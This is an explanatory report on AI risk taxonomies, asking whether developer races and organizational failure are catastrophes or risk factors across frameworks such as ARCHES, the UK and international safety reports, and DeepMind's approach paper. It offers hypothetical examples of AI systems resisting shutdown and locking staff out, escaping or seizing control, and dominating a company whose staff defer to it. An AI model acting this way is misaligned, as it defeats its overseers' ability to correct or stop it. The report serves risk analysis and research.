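# Races, Competition and Organizational Failure in AI Risk Taxonomies: Risks or Risk Factors?

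## What is the difference between a risk and a risk factor?

Most researchers' lists of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include misuse, in which somebody does harm with AI on purpose, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Some also include competition between AI developers or between states, and breakdowns inside the companies that build the systems. Others leave these two out because their writers regard competition and bad management as conditions that make misuse, misalignment and accidents more likely. The choice affects the total risk calculated by adding up the entries, and it may affect which remedies seem worth funding.

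A *catastrophe category* is an entry in a list of ways a catastrophe could happen, each meant to be distinct from the others. A *risk factor* is a condition that raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe that happens in some other listed way.

### Two lists in public health

Public health routinely separates risks from risk factors. The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running international effort to measure death and ill health, has one list for diseases and injuries, such as cancers and heart disease, and another for risk factors, such as smoking and alcohol use. Its 2023 round covered 375 diseases and injuries and 88 risk factors (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025).

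The first list counts each death once, under the cause that "initiated the series of events leading to death", as *Global, regional, and national age-sex specific mortality for 264 causes of death* explains. The second list estimates how many of these deaths would not have happened without smoking, or without alcohol. One death can have several causes on the second list, and *Global, regional, and national life expectancy, all-cause mortality, and cause-specific mortality* draws this same contrast.

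Mouth cancer illustrates the difference between the two lists. *Global, regional, and national burden of lip and oral cavity cancer*, which draws on the study's 2021 round, attributes 23.4% of the world's deaths from cancers of the lip and mouth to smoking, 19.2% to alcohol and 18.7% to chewing tobacco. These shares overlap. A man who smoked and drank may have developed cancer because of the combination, so that giving up either habit would have saved him, and his death then belongs in both shares. The list of diseases counts his death once, under lip and oral cavity cancer.

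*Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* distinguishes *attributable* burden (how much smaller today's burden would be if past exposure had been different) from *avoidable* burden (how much smaller the future burden could be if exposure changed now). For a catastrophe that has never happened, only avoidable burden makes sense, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

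### Ord's version for existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this arrangement to existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses its long-term potential. He has said that his earlier work in global health partly inspired this. People who study the burden of disease could ask how the world's ill health would change if smoking disappeared, and he wanted to ask similar questions about existential risk.

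Ord defines a risk factor as "a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe" (page 179 of his book, quoted in the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*). A security factor lowers that probability. An existential risk is more specific. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained that an asteroid or a supervolcano is a risk because the thing itself could destroy humanity. One can divide total existential risk into threats like these, or pick any condition and ask how much lower the total would be without it.

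Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which need not be an existential catastrophe itself. If a century without such a war were guaranteed, he argues, states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and several kinds of catastrophe would become less likely. He guesses that total existential risk would fall by about a tenth. Someone who works on calming relations between China and America may therefore reduce existential risk as much as someone who tracks asteroids, or much more.

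Ord adds two qualifications in the same interview. First, the contributions of different factors "don't have to add to one", because they overlap. After one factor is removed, removing the next reduces the risk by less than its own estimated contribution. Second, a factor's importance usually depends on the size of the risk it acts on. Two independent events with a one in a hundred chance each will coincide only once in ten thousand, so scenarios in which two rare disasters strike together seldom add much risk. A moderate condition that raises a large risk by a tenth can matter far more. Ord thinks climate change might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics in this way by straining governments, though he presents this as a sketch and not a finding.

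Climate change also shows that one thing can be both a risk and a risk factor, since the terms describe two ways of contributing to a catastrophe. Ord puts the chance that it directly causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand, mostly because the models could be missing some mechanism. He guesses that it adds between 0.1% and 1% to total existential risk by making other catastrophes more likely.

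Ord calls the concept of a risk factor "a dangerous observation". Almost everything people already value, including education, affects existential risk slightly, and he worries that people will relabel what they were already doing as work on existential risk.

### The causal definition

"Increases the probability" needs tightening. For a condition F and a catastrophe C, F is a risk factor for C if

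P(C | do(F)) > P(C | do(not F)).

The left side is the probability of the catastrophe if somebody brings F about, and the right side is its probability if somebody prevents F. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes changing something from merely observing it. Epidemiologists also require a causal link. According to *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years*, a risk factor must be "causally associated" with a higher probability of disease.

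Without the "do", the definition makes the relation between risks and risk factors symmetric, as a forum post called *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* shows. Suppose Y is a factor for X whenever Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X). Multiplying both sides by Pr(Y) gives Pr(X and Y) > Pr(X)Pr(Y), and dividing by Pr(X) gives Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y). If war is a factor for a pandemic, then a pandemic must also be a factor for war. The post concludes that there may not be much of a difference between risks and risk factors. A reply citing Pearl attributes the problem to correlation, which has no direction. Newton's F = ma has no direction either, yet pushing a sofa is what causes it to move. The reply seems right, because the algebra refutes the correlational definition but not the causal one.

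Correlation can also mislead through a common cause, and for races this is the more serious worry. In an invented example, AI becomes very powerful in half of all possible futures. In those futures a race breaks out 80% of the time and a catastrophe happens 10% of the time. In the other half AI stays weaker, a race breaks out 20% of the time and a catastrophe happens 2% of the time. Races have no influence on catastrophes in either half. Even so, a catastrophe happens in 8.4% of all futures with a race and 3.6% of those without one, because more powerful AI makes both races and catastrophes more likely. Stopping every race would leave the overall probability of catastrophe at 6%. Calling races a risk factor therefore requires more than showing that races and catastrophes tend to occur together.

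In a later update to his book, Ord draws a related distinction between changing a risk and changing the estimate of it. People lowered the risk from climate change by cutting emissions below what they would have been. Evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than scientists had feared lowered the estimate of the risk without making the world safer. Similarly, news of a race can raise an estimate of AI risk for reasons unrelated to what the race causes.

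The right side of the inequality depends on what replaces F. Epidemiologists use a fixed baseline, the "theoretical minimum risk exposure level" described in *Alcohol-attributable cancer mortality in the United States, 1990–2023*, and for a habit like drinking it is at least clear what less of it would look like. A race has no such obvious baseline. It could end because of a treaty or because one company got so far ahead that nobody tried to catch up. These two outcomes might carry very different risks, so a claim about how much risk a race adds is incomplete unless the alternative is specified.

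### The terms, with examples

The definition applies to any condition, so the next step is to say which conditions are in dispute. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm that a person or group brings about on purpose with AI | A terrorist group designs a pathogen with an AI model's help and releases it |
| Misalignment | An AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend | A system that runs a company's servers resists shutdown and locks the staff out |
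| Accident | Harm that nobody intended and that follows from a fault or mistake, with no AI pursuing a goal of its own | An AI controller misreads a broken sensor and blacks out a region |
| Race | Competition between AI developers or states in which each has reason to give up safety for speed | Two companies each cut a month of testing because each expects the other to release first |
| Organizational failure | A breakdown inside a developer or user of AI, such as weak safety culture, poor procedures or yielding to commercial pressure, that lets harm through | Managers shelve an engineer's warning to keep a launch date |
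| Proximate cause | The last event or failure in the causal chain before the harm | In the blackout, the controller's command to cut the power |

Some writers use "accident" more broadly and put misalignment under it. Here the two stay separate.

A race can create risk even when nobody is reckless. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said of technology in general that if one country holds off, others may push ahead and produce a similar amount of risk, so holding off does little to improve safety. He compared this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view and all end up worse off.

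Other fields have their own terms for this distinction. "Hazard" often means an entry on the main list of risks, as in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, where hazards make up the overall risk. Disaster researchers use the word more narrowly, calling an earthquake a hazard but badly built houses a vulnerability. *Democratising Risk* criticises the study of existential risk for "simplistic, threat-based models" that lag behind practice in disaster research. On this view, a list of threats is a poor starting point however races are classified. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, uses "risk source" for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things, so the term does not separate a cause from a contributing condition. "Amplifier" is an informal word for a risk factor.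 It suggests that the factor multiplies a danger already present, which may or may not be true of a race. The rest of this report uses "risk factor".

### Exclusive and exhaustive lists

A list is *exclusive* if no catastrophe fits more than one entry, and *exhaustive* if every catastrophe fits at least one. If a list is both, its entries add up to the total. *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability* uses categories of disability that are exclusive and exhaustive, so the figures at each level sum to the level above. Its counts of people who have a disease do not sum this way, because one person can have several diseases.

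If smoking is added to a list of diseases that includes lung cancer and heart disease, the categories are no longer mutually exclusive. A smoker who dies of lung cancer fits two of them, and anyone who adds up the totals will count that death twice. Smoking is as deadly as before, but the list is wrong because it includes a cause of lung cancer alongside lung cancer itself.

If a list of AI catastrophes includes misalignment, races and organizational failure, a single catastrophe can fit all three entries. Suppose two companies are racing and one of them cuts its tests short. Its managers set aside a warning, and the company releases a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe.

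A sorting rule can restore exclusivity, but where a catastrophe is placed then depends on the rule. The forum post on risks and risk factors gives the example of a pandemic that devastates humanity, followed by a war that finishes civilization off. Sorting by proximate cause puts this catastrophe under war, while the burden-of-disease rule, which uses the cause that started the chain, puts it under the pandemic. For the two companies, the proximate cause is what the misaligned system did, and the start of the chain is the race. If races are on the list, the burden-of-disease rule will therefore move a large part of misalignment into the race entry. Public health avoids this only because people decided what kinds of thing could go on the first list before any sorting began, and smoking was not one of them.

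The reply to the post defines a factor more loosely, as whatever lies outside the problem someone is working on. Great-power conflict is an external factor for someone working on biological threats, and bioterrorism is one for someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. This definition describes well how people choose their labels, but it doesn't help anyone add up the entries, because that requires a single list.

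Ord's phrase about the thing "itself" suggests a test for whether a race deserves its own entry. The test is whether a race would still make a catastrophe more likely if every other entry were blocked, so that there was no misuse, no misalignment and no accident. If it would not, the race is only a risk factor, and a list without it can be exhaustive. If it would, a list without it omits what writers on structural risk describe, which is harm that arises from the incentives of many actors with no single one at fault.

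## Which frameworks treat them as factors that make other catastrophes more likely, and why?

Some frameworks leave races off their list of catastrophes and record them separately, as conditions that make catastrophes more likely. Researchers and governments have done this in several ways since 2016. They agree fairly well on how to classify competition but much less on organizational failure, which some treat as a condition, some treat as part of the catastrophe, and some barely mention.

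### Competition in a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a standard engineering diagram that puts a disaster at the top and traces it back to the failures that could cause it. The method comes from the nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and it links the failures through logic gates. The event above an AND gate can happen only if every failure below it does, while an OR gate requires just one.

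*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a tree to describe one kind of disaster, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. Blocking any one of six conditions would prevent this, because it happens only if all six hold: superintelligence is possible by this route, somebody builds the first self-improving system, containment fails, human attempts to give the system safe goals fail, the system does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

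No box in the tree represents competition. Barrett and Baum mention a race as a reason developers might launch without waiting for a mathematical proof that the system's goals are safe. They also list a competing team as a possible adversary who tampers with those goals, along with a rogue employee, a misguided governing body or another AI. Organizational failure has no box either, although some of its results do. One box covers developers who never try to make the goals safe, and another covers mistakes in carrying out a sound plan, such as a coding error.

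Barrett and Baum combine their fault tree with an *influence diagram*, in which an arrow means that one thing changes the chance of another. They use the arrows for remedies. Encouraging safety research, for instance, acts on 30 separate boxes, and its effect may differ from box to box. A race could easily be added in the same way, drawn once outside the tree with arrows to whatever it affects. This makes the idea of a risk factor more precise, because the race would change the chances of events already in the tree without adding a new disaster.

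Barrett and Baum repeat a suggestion from earlier writers that an AI system built sooner would improve itself more slowly, because its hardware and programming tools would be worse, and a slower process is easier to contain. Building it sooner also leaves less time to work out how to make it safe. A race that brings the date forward may therefore increase the chance of containing the system but reduce the chance of giving it safe goals. Whether the race is a risk factor for this catastrophe depends on which effect is larger.

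A race can also make failures more likely to happen together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires two failures, one of containment and one of safe goals. Each has a 20% chance of happening without a race and a 60% chance with one, and the two are independent in either case. If the chance of a race is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the average of 4% without a race and 36% with one. An analyst who multiplied the overall probability of each failure, 40%, would get only 16%, which is too low because the two failures tend to happen in the same futures. A risk diagram therefore has to include the race, even if the race is only a factor.

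Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to their tree because they thought the values were too uncertain, so their model shows where a race could have an effect but not how large it would be.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, worried that most discussion followed a single story, in which a research group builds a superintelligent system that escapes and takes over. He broke the story into parts that can vary separately. One part is how an AI system becomes free to act, since it may escape, its makers may release it deliberately, or it may stay officially confined while people do whatever it advises. He lists economic benefit or competitive pressure as one reason for a deliberate release, along with criminal or terrorist aims, ethical conviction, desperation and confidence that the system is safe.

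In Sotala's scheme, competition therefore explains only why the makers release an AI system. A catastrophe still requires the system to go on to do damage. Organizational failure can give a system control without anyone releasing it. Sotala imagines a company whose AI adviser has never yet been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by contradicting it, and the system controls the company in practice.

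He also describes rivalry among AI systems, as distinct from a race between developers. A system that would have a better chance of taking over if it prepared for longer may act early because it expects another system to act first. In one of his scenarios, many developers build unaligned prototypes, which attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Classifying this scenario as misalignment is correct, but preventing it might depend on how many developers there are.

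### One step and two steps from extinction

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) draw the most explicit distinction between catastrophes and the conditions that make them more likely. They wanted to help AI researchers choose work that lowers the risk of human extinction. Their central concept is *prepotent* AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be transformative and unstoppable. They call a prepotent AI that is misaligned with human survival a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI).

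Critch and Krueger sort risks by how many causal steps they are from extinction. Tier 1 contains the ways MPAI could come to be deployed, which are one step away. Tier 2 contains "hazardous social conditions" that make Tier 1 events more likely, which puts them two steps away.

A short series of questions sorts the events in Tier 1, and the first "yes" settles the type:

1. Was no single team mainly responsible for the technology? This is uncoordinated development (Type 1a).
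2. Did the team fail to recognize that the system was prepotent or would become so? This is unrecognized prepotence (Type 1b).
3. Did the team fail to recognize that it was misaligned or would become so? This is unrecognized misalignment (Type 1c).
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? This is involuntary deployment (Type 1d).
5. Anything left over is voluntary deployment (Type 1e).

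Because the types are applied in a fixed order and the last covers all remaining cases, every deployment of MPAI gets exactly one type. Tier 2, which has no such guarantee, lists four conditions: unsafe development races (Type 2a), economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement and poor public discussion of existential risk from AI. Critch and Krueger say the list is incomplete.

In their description of Type 2a, two teams compete for the wealth or power that a successful system would bring, and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. Even if both teams understand the difficulty of aligning their systems, they may still move money and staff away from safety to stay ahead.

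Critch and Krueger argue that such a race raises the probability of all five Tier 1 types. The argument is most direct for unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment, since a team that spends less on safety is less likely to discover what its system can do or what it will pursue. Involuntary deployment becomes more likely because security is hard to build in a hurry. This type includes accidental releases, thefts, and cases where a deployed system becomes dangerous through later interactions that its developers failed to control. Voluntary deployment becomes more likely if one competitor is an army or a terrorist group, which might use its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow the others.

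In uncoordinated development, the danger instead comes from the combination of several teams' work. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A deploys a system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks one important ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm, and Group A's system learns from it and becomes prepotent. Some people in each group might have foreseen this, but each group had reason to continue with its own product. They compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because it benefits their own economies.

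Critch and Krueger explain how the race could lead to each type of event, but they don't estimate the size of any of the effects, and they say they aren't predicting that the scenarios will happen. A critic can accept one explanation and reject another. For example, someone might agree that hurried developers have poor security but doubt that a terrorist group will ever be among the competitors.

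The earlier example of two racing companies shows how the sorting works, assuming their system is prepotent and everyone involved knows it. One company's managers set aside a warning and release a misaligned system. If they thought the warning was mistaken, the event is unrecognized misalignment. If they believed it, the event is voluntary deployment. Critch and Krueger suggest uncoordinated development as the better description when developers are too disorganized to reach a clear view of what they have built, which might be the case if an engineer knows about the misalignment and a manager doesn't. Under each reading, the catastrophe has one type, and the race stays in Tier 2 as the reason the tests were short.

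Critch and Krueger treat organizational failure differently from races. No Tier 2 condition covers weak safety culture or bad management. They include developers' lapses in the Tier 1 types instead. If a team never tries to assess its system's power, that lapse falls under unrecognized prepotence. A careless release, which they liken to a nuclear plant meltdown, falls under involuntary deployment. A reader who wanted to know how much extinction risk would fall if every developer had excellent procedures would have to combine parts of several types.

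The scheme's five types cover every way of deploying MPAI, but they leave out AI catastrophes that involve no such system. If a terrorist group used an ordinary AI model to design a pathogen, for example, the pathogen would cause the deaths. Critch and Krueger call technologies like this pathogen "hazardous deliverables" and set them aside. A race between AI developers might well make that catastrophe more likely too, but the diagram does not show that link.

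Changes in Tier 1 can also affect Tier 2. Critch and Krueger warn that progress in making one AI system serve one person reliably could make developers more willing to deploy, and so intensify a race. A remedy for misalignment would then worsen a condition that contributes to it. The distinction between the tiers still holds, but "upstream" describes only one part of a loop. An estimate of how much a piece of alignment research lowers the risk should therefore include its effect on the race.

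### Official reports

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, takes a similar approach. It groups individual risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. An earlier part covers "cross cutting risk factors", which the paper defines as "technical and societal conditions that could aggravate a number of particular risks".

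The UK government discusses competition under the heading of insufficient incentives for developers to invest in reducing risk. As with pollution, a company whose AI system harms the public bears only part of the cost, so it spends too little on preventing the harm. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that commits to strict safety standards on its own may lose ground to others that don't, and all of them may end up investing too little. The government calls this a possible "race to the bottom" and expects it to be worse if technical progress stays fast.

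The next factor is market concentration. Training the most capable models is expensive, which favours large companies, and an early lead may grow if the leader can use its own AI to speed up its research. The government therefore lists both too much competition and too little as conditions that could worsen other risks. A merger of all the leading developers would end the race between them but greatly increase concentration, and the discussion paper doesn't specify which alternative to a race the government has in mind.

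The discussion paper also brings up competition under loss of control, which it lists as a risk. As AI systems become more capable, companies and governments have stronger competitive reasons to hand decisions over to them, and taking control back becomes harder. The paper therefore treats competition both as a general condition and as part of how a particular risk arises, so a reader who looks only at the factors will miss part of what the government thinks competition does.

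The government gives headings to related subjects, such as the absence of established safety standards, but not to organizational failure. It also mentions that developers' security practices affect how easily somebody could steal a model, but it doesn't discuss safety culture as a condition in its own right.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) groups 13 risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A separate part covers cross-cutting risk factors, divided into technical and societal ones. Neither competition between developers nor weak safety culture is among the 13 risks, so both fit most naturally under the societal risk factors.

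Market concentration was a risk factor in the discussion paper, but the interim report lists it as a systemic risk, in the same entry as "single points of failure". The change is reasonable because if thousands of hospitals and banks depend on one company's model, a single fault can affect them all, and dependence on that company is then a large part of the harm. But concentration is still a risk factor when it weakens a company's reasons to be careful, so it can be both a risk and a risk factor, as Ord says climate change is.

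The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report is organized around three questions: what the systems can do, what emerging risks they pose, and how people can manage those risks. Risk factors are not one of the three main subjects, so competition fits either inside the account of a particular risk or among the difficulties of managing risks.

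These two placements give different impressions. Calling a race a difficulty of risk management suggests that it stops people from dealing with a danger that already exists. A race may do that, for example by making a company skip a test, but it may also create the danger by leading the company to build a system it would otherwise not have built.

### Amplifiers, and a category for structural harm

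*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, makes structural harm a category of risk but leaves the race outside it. This answers the objection that a list of risks that omits the race may have no entry for structural risk.

This framework sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, it is a person who intends harm, and in misalignment, it is the AI system. In *systemic risk*, responsibility is spread over many people and systems. Examples include extreme concentration of power, mass unemployment and failures that cascade through connected infrastructure. The framework lists the AI race separately as a "risk amplifier", along with accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability.

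Suppose companies automate as fast as they can to keep up with one another, and within a few years most people have lost their income and political influence, even though every AI system did what its owner wanted. Grey and Segerie can classify this outcome as a systemic risk and record the competition as an amplifier, so the race doesn't need its own entry. This seems the best arrangement available for anyone who wants to treat the race as a factor, because it works even if a race can do harm without misuse or misalignment.

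However, "amplifier" is an odd word for competition in this case. If the companies automated only because they were competing with each other, there may have been little danger to amplify.

Organizational failure is divided into indifference and accidents. Indifference means that companies accept known risks because profits are at stake, as when a company launches a system despite knowing that its tests are inadequate. Accidents are failures that happen despite good intentions because complex systems interact in ways nobody expected. A company that cares about safety but has confused procedures fits better under accidents. The distinction is useful because a fine might change the first company's behaviour but have little effect on the second.

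Treating accidents as an amplifier, and so leaving them off the main list of risks, makes the list shorter but possibly incomplete. When the AI controller misreads a broken sensor and blacks out a region, it isn't misuse, because nobody meant any harm. Nor does it fit Grey and Segerie's description of misalignment as a system's pursuit of goals that conflict with what people wanted, because the controller had no such goal. The blackout may count as systemic if it spreads through connected infrastructure, but if one system causes all the damage by itself, it has no obvious category.

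Grey and Segerie also claim that amplifiers make every category of risk more likely and more severe. This claim is stronger than the definition of a risk factor requires, and it needs a separate argument for each category. A race plausibly raises the risk of misuse if developers skimp on safeguards or fail to protect their models from theft. It is less clear that a race makes a given terrorist attack deadlier once the attackers have the model. Some amplifiers could also offset each other, for instance if unpredictable results made the leading companies more cautious.

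### Why the same condition changes sides

Critch and Krueger treat human enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI, as a social condition, while Grey and Segerie list it as a systemic risk. Critch and Krueger also treat economic displacement as a condition, while the UK government counts labour market disruption as a societal harm. These writers could agree on the facts and still classify the problems differently, because Critch and Krueger measure everything by its contribution to extinction, and people can be poor or weak without dying out. The others also care about harms far short of extinction, so they consider mass unemployment bad enough to list.

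What counts as a factor therefore depends on the outcome the writer wants to prevent. This helps explain why writers so consistently classify races as factors. Whichever outcome they want to prevent, hardly any of them think two companies' hurry to release a product is a catastrophe in itself, and they worry instead about what it leads to. Organizational failure is harder to classify because the same careless act can both make an accident likely and trigger it.

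How prominent a race looks also depends on whether the analyst works backward or forward. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back, so the nearest causes are things like failed containment. An *event tree* starts from a first event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a power cut at a nuclear plant. If the first event is the start of a race, every branch begins with the race, which then looks like the main subject, even though a fault tree could describe the same facts.

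### The case for separating them, and what it costs

The best argument for listing conditions such as races separately from risks is that it avoids double counting. A rushed release of a misaligned system then counts only under misalignment, and an arrow from the race to misalignment can still show how the two are connected.

Even with races removed from the list of risks, the remaining categories can overlap. Grey and Segerie say that their categories do, and that most real cases will combine several. For example, somebody might deliberately corrupt a model's training to produce a misaligned system, which fits both misuse and misalignment with no race involved. Critch and Krueger avoid this overlap within Tier 1 by asking their questions in a fixed order. Anyone who wants to add up risks needs such a rule as well as a separate list of factors.

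Putting risks in causal order also helps with choosing remedies. In Critch and Krueger's scheme, a credible agreement between competitors to slow down would affect all five types of deployment, while better protection against theft would affect mostly one. Placing the race and misalignment in separate tiers makes it clear that money spent on slowing the race may also reduce misalignment, whereas a single list suggests that a funder should choose between them. The tiers don't show which remedy is the better use of money, since a weak effect on five types may be worth less than a strong effect on one.

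The main drawback of treating these as risk factors is that summaries tend to leave them out. In the interim report, the section on societal risk factors takes up about two pages of a 27-page chapter. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio summarized the main conclusions of the work he had chaired. He listed the three groups of risks with examples of each, from scams and deepfakes to privacy, then said that several technical and societal risk factors underpin them, but he named none in that passage. Someone who read only this list would learn that copyright is a risk of AI but might not learn that competition between developers is relevant to safety.

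A scheme that gave races and organizational failure categories of their own would avoid this problem, because any summary of the categories would mention them. That is an advantage for a document that most people will know only from its headings. But the advantage is only in presentation, and careful editing can also make risk factors prominent. For example, the UK government put its risk factors before its risks, and Grey and Segerie name competitive pressure in their abstract.

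Nobody has a complete list of risk factors. Critch and Krueger name four, Grey and Segerie name five, and the UK government has six headings. Competition is one of the few factors that all three lists share. Ord's worry that almost anything can be a risk factor applies to each of them. A list of catastrophes can at least aim to be exhaustive, so a missing entry counts as a mistake. When a list of factors leaves out safety culture, it is hard to tell whether the writers thought it unimportant or just didn't try to list everything.

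The table compares where the frameworks put the two conditions.

| Framework | Race | Organizational failure |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | No box of its own; a reason to launch early, and a competing team as one possible adversary | No box of its own; some results appear, such as making no attempt at safe goals |
| Sotala | One reason why developers release an AI system | Appears in an example where staff dare not contradict an AI adviser |
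| Critch and Krueger | Tier 2 condition (Type 2a) that raises all five Tier 1 types | Inside Tier 1, mainly as unrecognized prepotence and involuntary deployment |
| UK government, discussion paper | Cross-cutting risk factor, under insufficient incentives; also part of loss of control | No heading; missing safety standards come closest |
| Interim report | Not among the 13 risks; societal risk factors have a separate section | Not among the 13 risks; societal risk factors have a separate section |
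| Grey and Segerie | Risk amplifier | Two risk amplifiers, indifference and accidents |

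## Could a race cause a catastrophe without misuse, misalignment or accident?

A race has a claim to its own entry on the list if it could still cause a catastrophe after somebody had prevented every misuse, misalignment and accident. The *residual risk of a race* is the probability of the catastrophes that would be left over:

P(C | do(race), do(no M)) − P(C | do(no race), do(no M)),

where C is a catastrophe and M is any misuse, misalignment or accident. Nobody can measure this difference, because both terms describe an imaginary world in which AI never fails and nobody abuses it. But one can look for scenarios that would make it greater than zero.

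The answer depends on how broadly the three categories are defined. If "accident" means anything that nobody wanted, and "misuse" means any harmful decision, then every catastrophe fits one of them and the question is pointless. Carelessness is the hardest case to classify. Commenters on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagreed about whether harm from negligence counts as an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it could, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. On this usage, a catastrophe caused by careless companies would still count as an accident, even if a race had made them careless.

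### Structural risk

Writers on AI risk used to divide it mainly into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. They gave railways before the First World War as an example of a technology contributing to harm without misuse or accident. On one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

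Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would change if one person behaved differently. A more cautious engineer might prevent an accident, and a terrorist without access to a model can't misuse it. In many other situations, the risk would stay about the same whichever individual changed. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

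Part of their argument is that competition affects how people build AI. One example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car detected her in time for its emergency brake to work, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive. This was an accident, and the pressure on the engineers was a risk factor for it.

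AI might change the situations in which people make decisions, putting even sensible leaders under pressure to do dangerous things without any accident or misuse. A race could add risk beyond misuse, misalignment and accidents only by causing harm of this kind.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. According to the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one could instead define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

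Google DeepMind has since made structural risk a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The paper groups risks into four areas.

| Area | What happens | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
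| Misalignment | The AI system does something that it knows the developer didn't intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realizing it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and similar conditions |

Shah and colleagues say their list of risk areas "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. They wanted to group risks that call for similar remedies. They leave structural risks out of their plan because a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

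Their definition counts harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The residual test is stricter, and counts only harm that would remain after every such problem was fixed. Suppose five companies are each about to release a misaligned system, and any one of the five would cause a catastrophe. The risk is structural because fixing one system leaves four, but none of it is residual because fixing all five removes it. A race could therefore create a great deal of structural risk and no residual risk.

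### War over AI

A race could start a war before anyone has built AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Many supporters of racing expect AGI to give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A government that believes this has a reason to attack a rival that is close to succeeding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an attack is especially plausible if the rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

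An example with invented numbers shows why the promise matters. A government values its independence at 100 and thinks a rival with AGI would have a 50% chance of taking it away, so its expected loss from waiting is 50. If the government would lose only 30 by attacking, and the attack would certainly stop the rival, attacking looks better. If the rival could make a promise binding enough to lower the chance of domination to 20%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 20 and the government would have no reason to attack.

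Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would really give anyone such an advantage, but a government's mistaken belief that it would could start the same war. Jedlička (2026) similarly argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt societies before the AI arrives, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

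AI could also make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Deterrence requires each state to be able to strike back after an attack, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fear that AI will help states find missiles and submarines that were previously safe from a first strike. A state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting fighting need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

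Automated escalation is harder to classify. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make the AI race one of the four risk categories in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They expect competition to push armed forces towards autonomous weapons and AI-run cyberattacks. Accidents could then spiral out of control before people had time to intervene. They recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. If two automated systems exchanged strikes within seconds, nobody would have time to step in as Arkhipov did.

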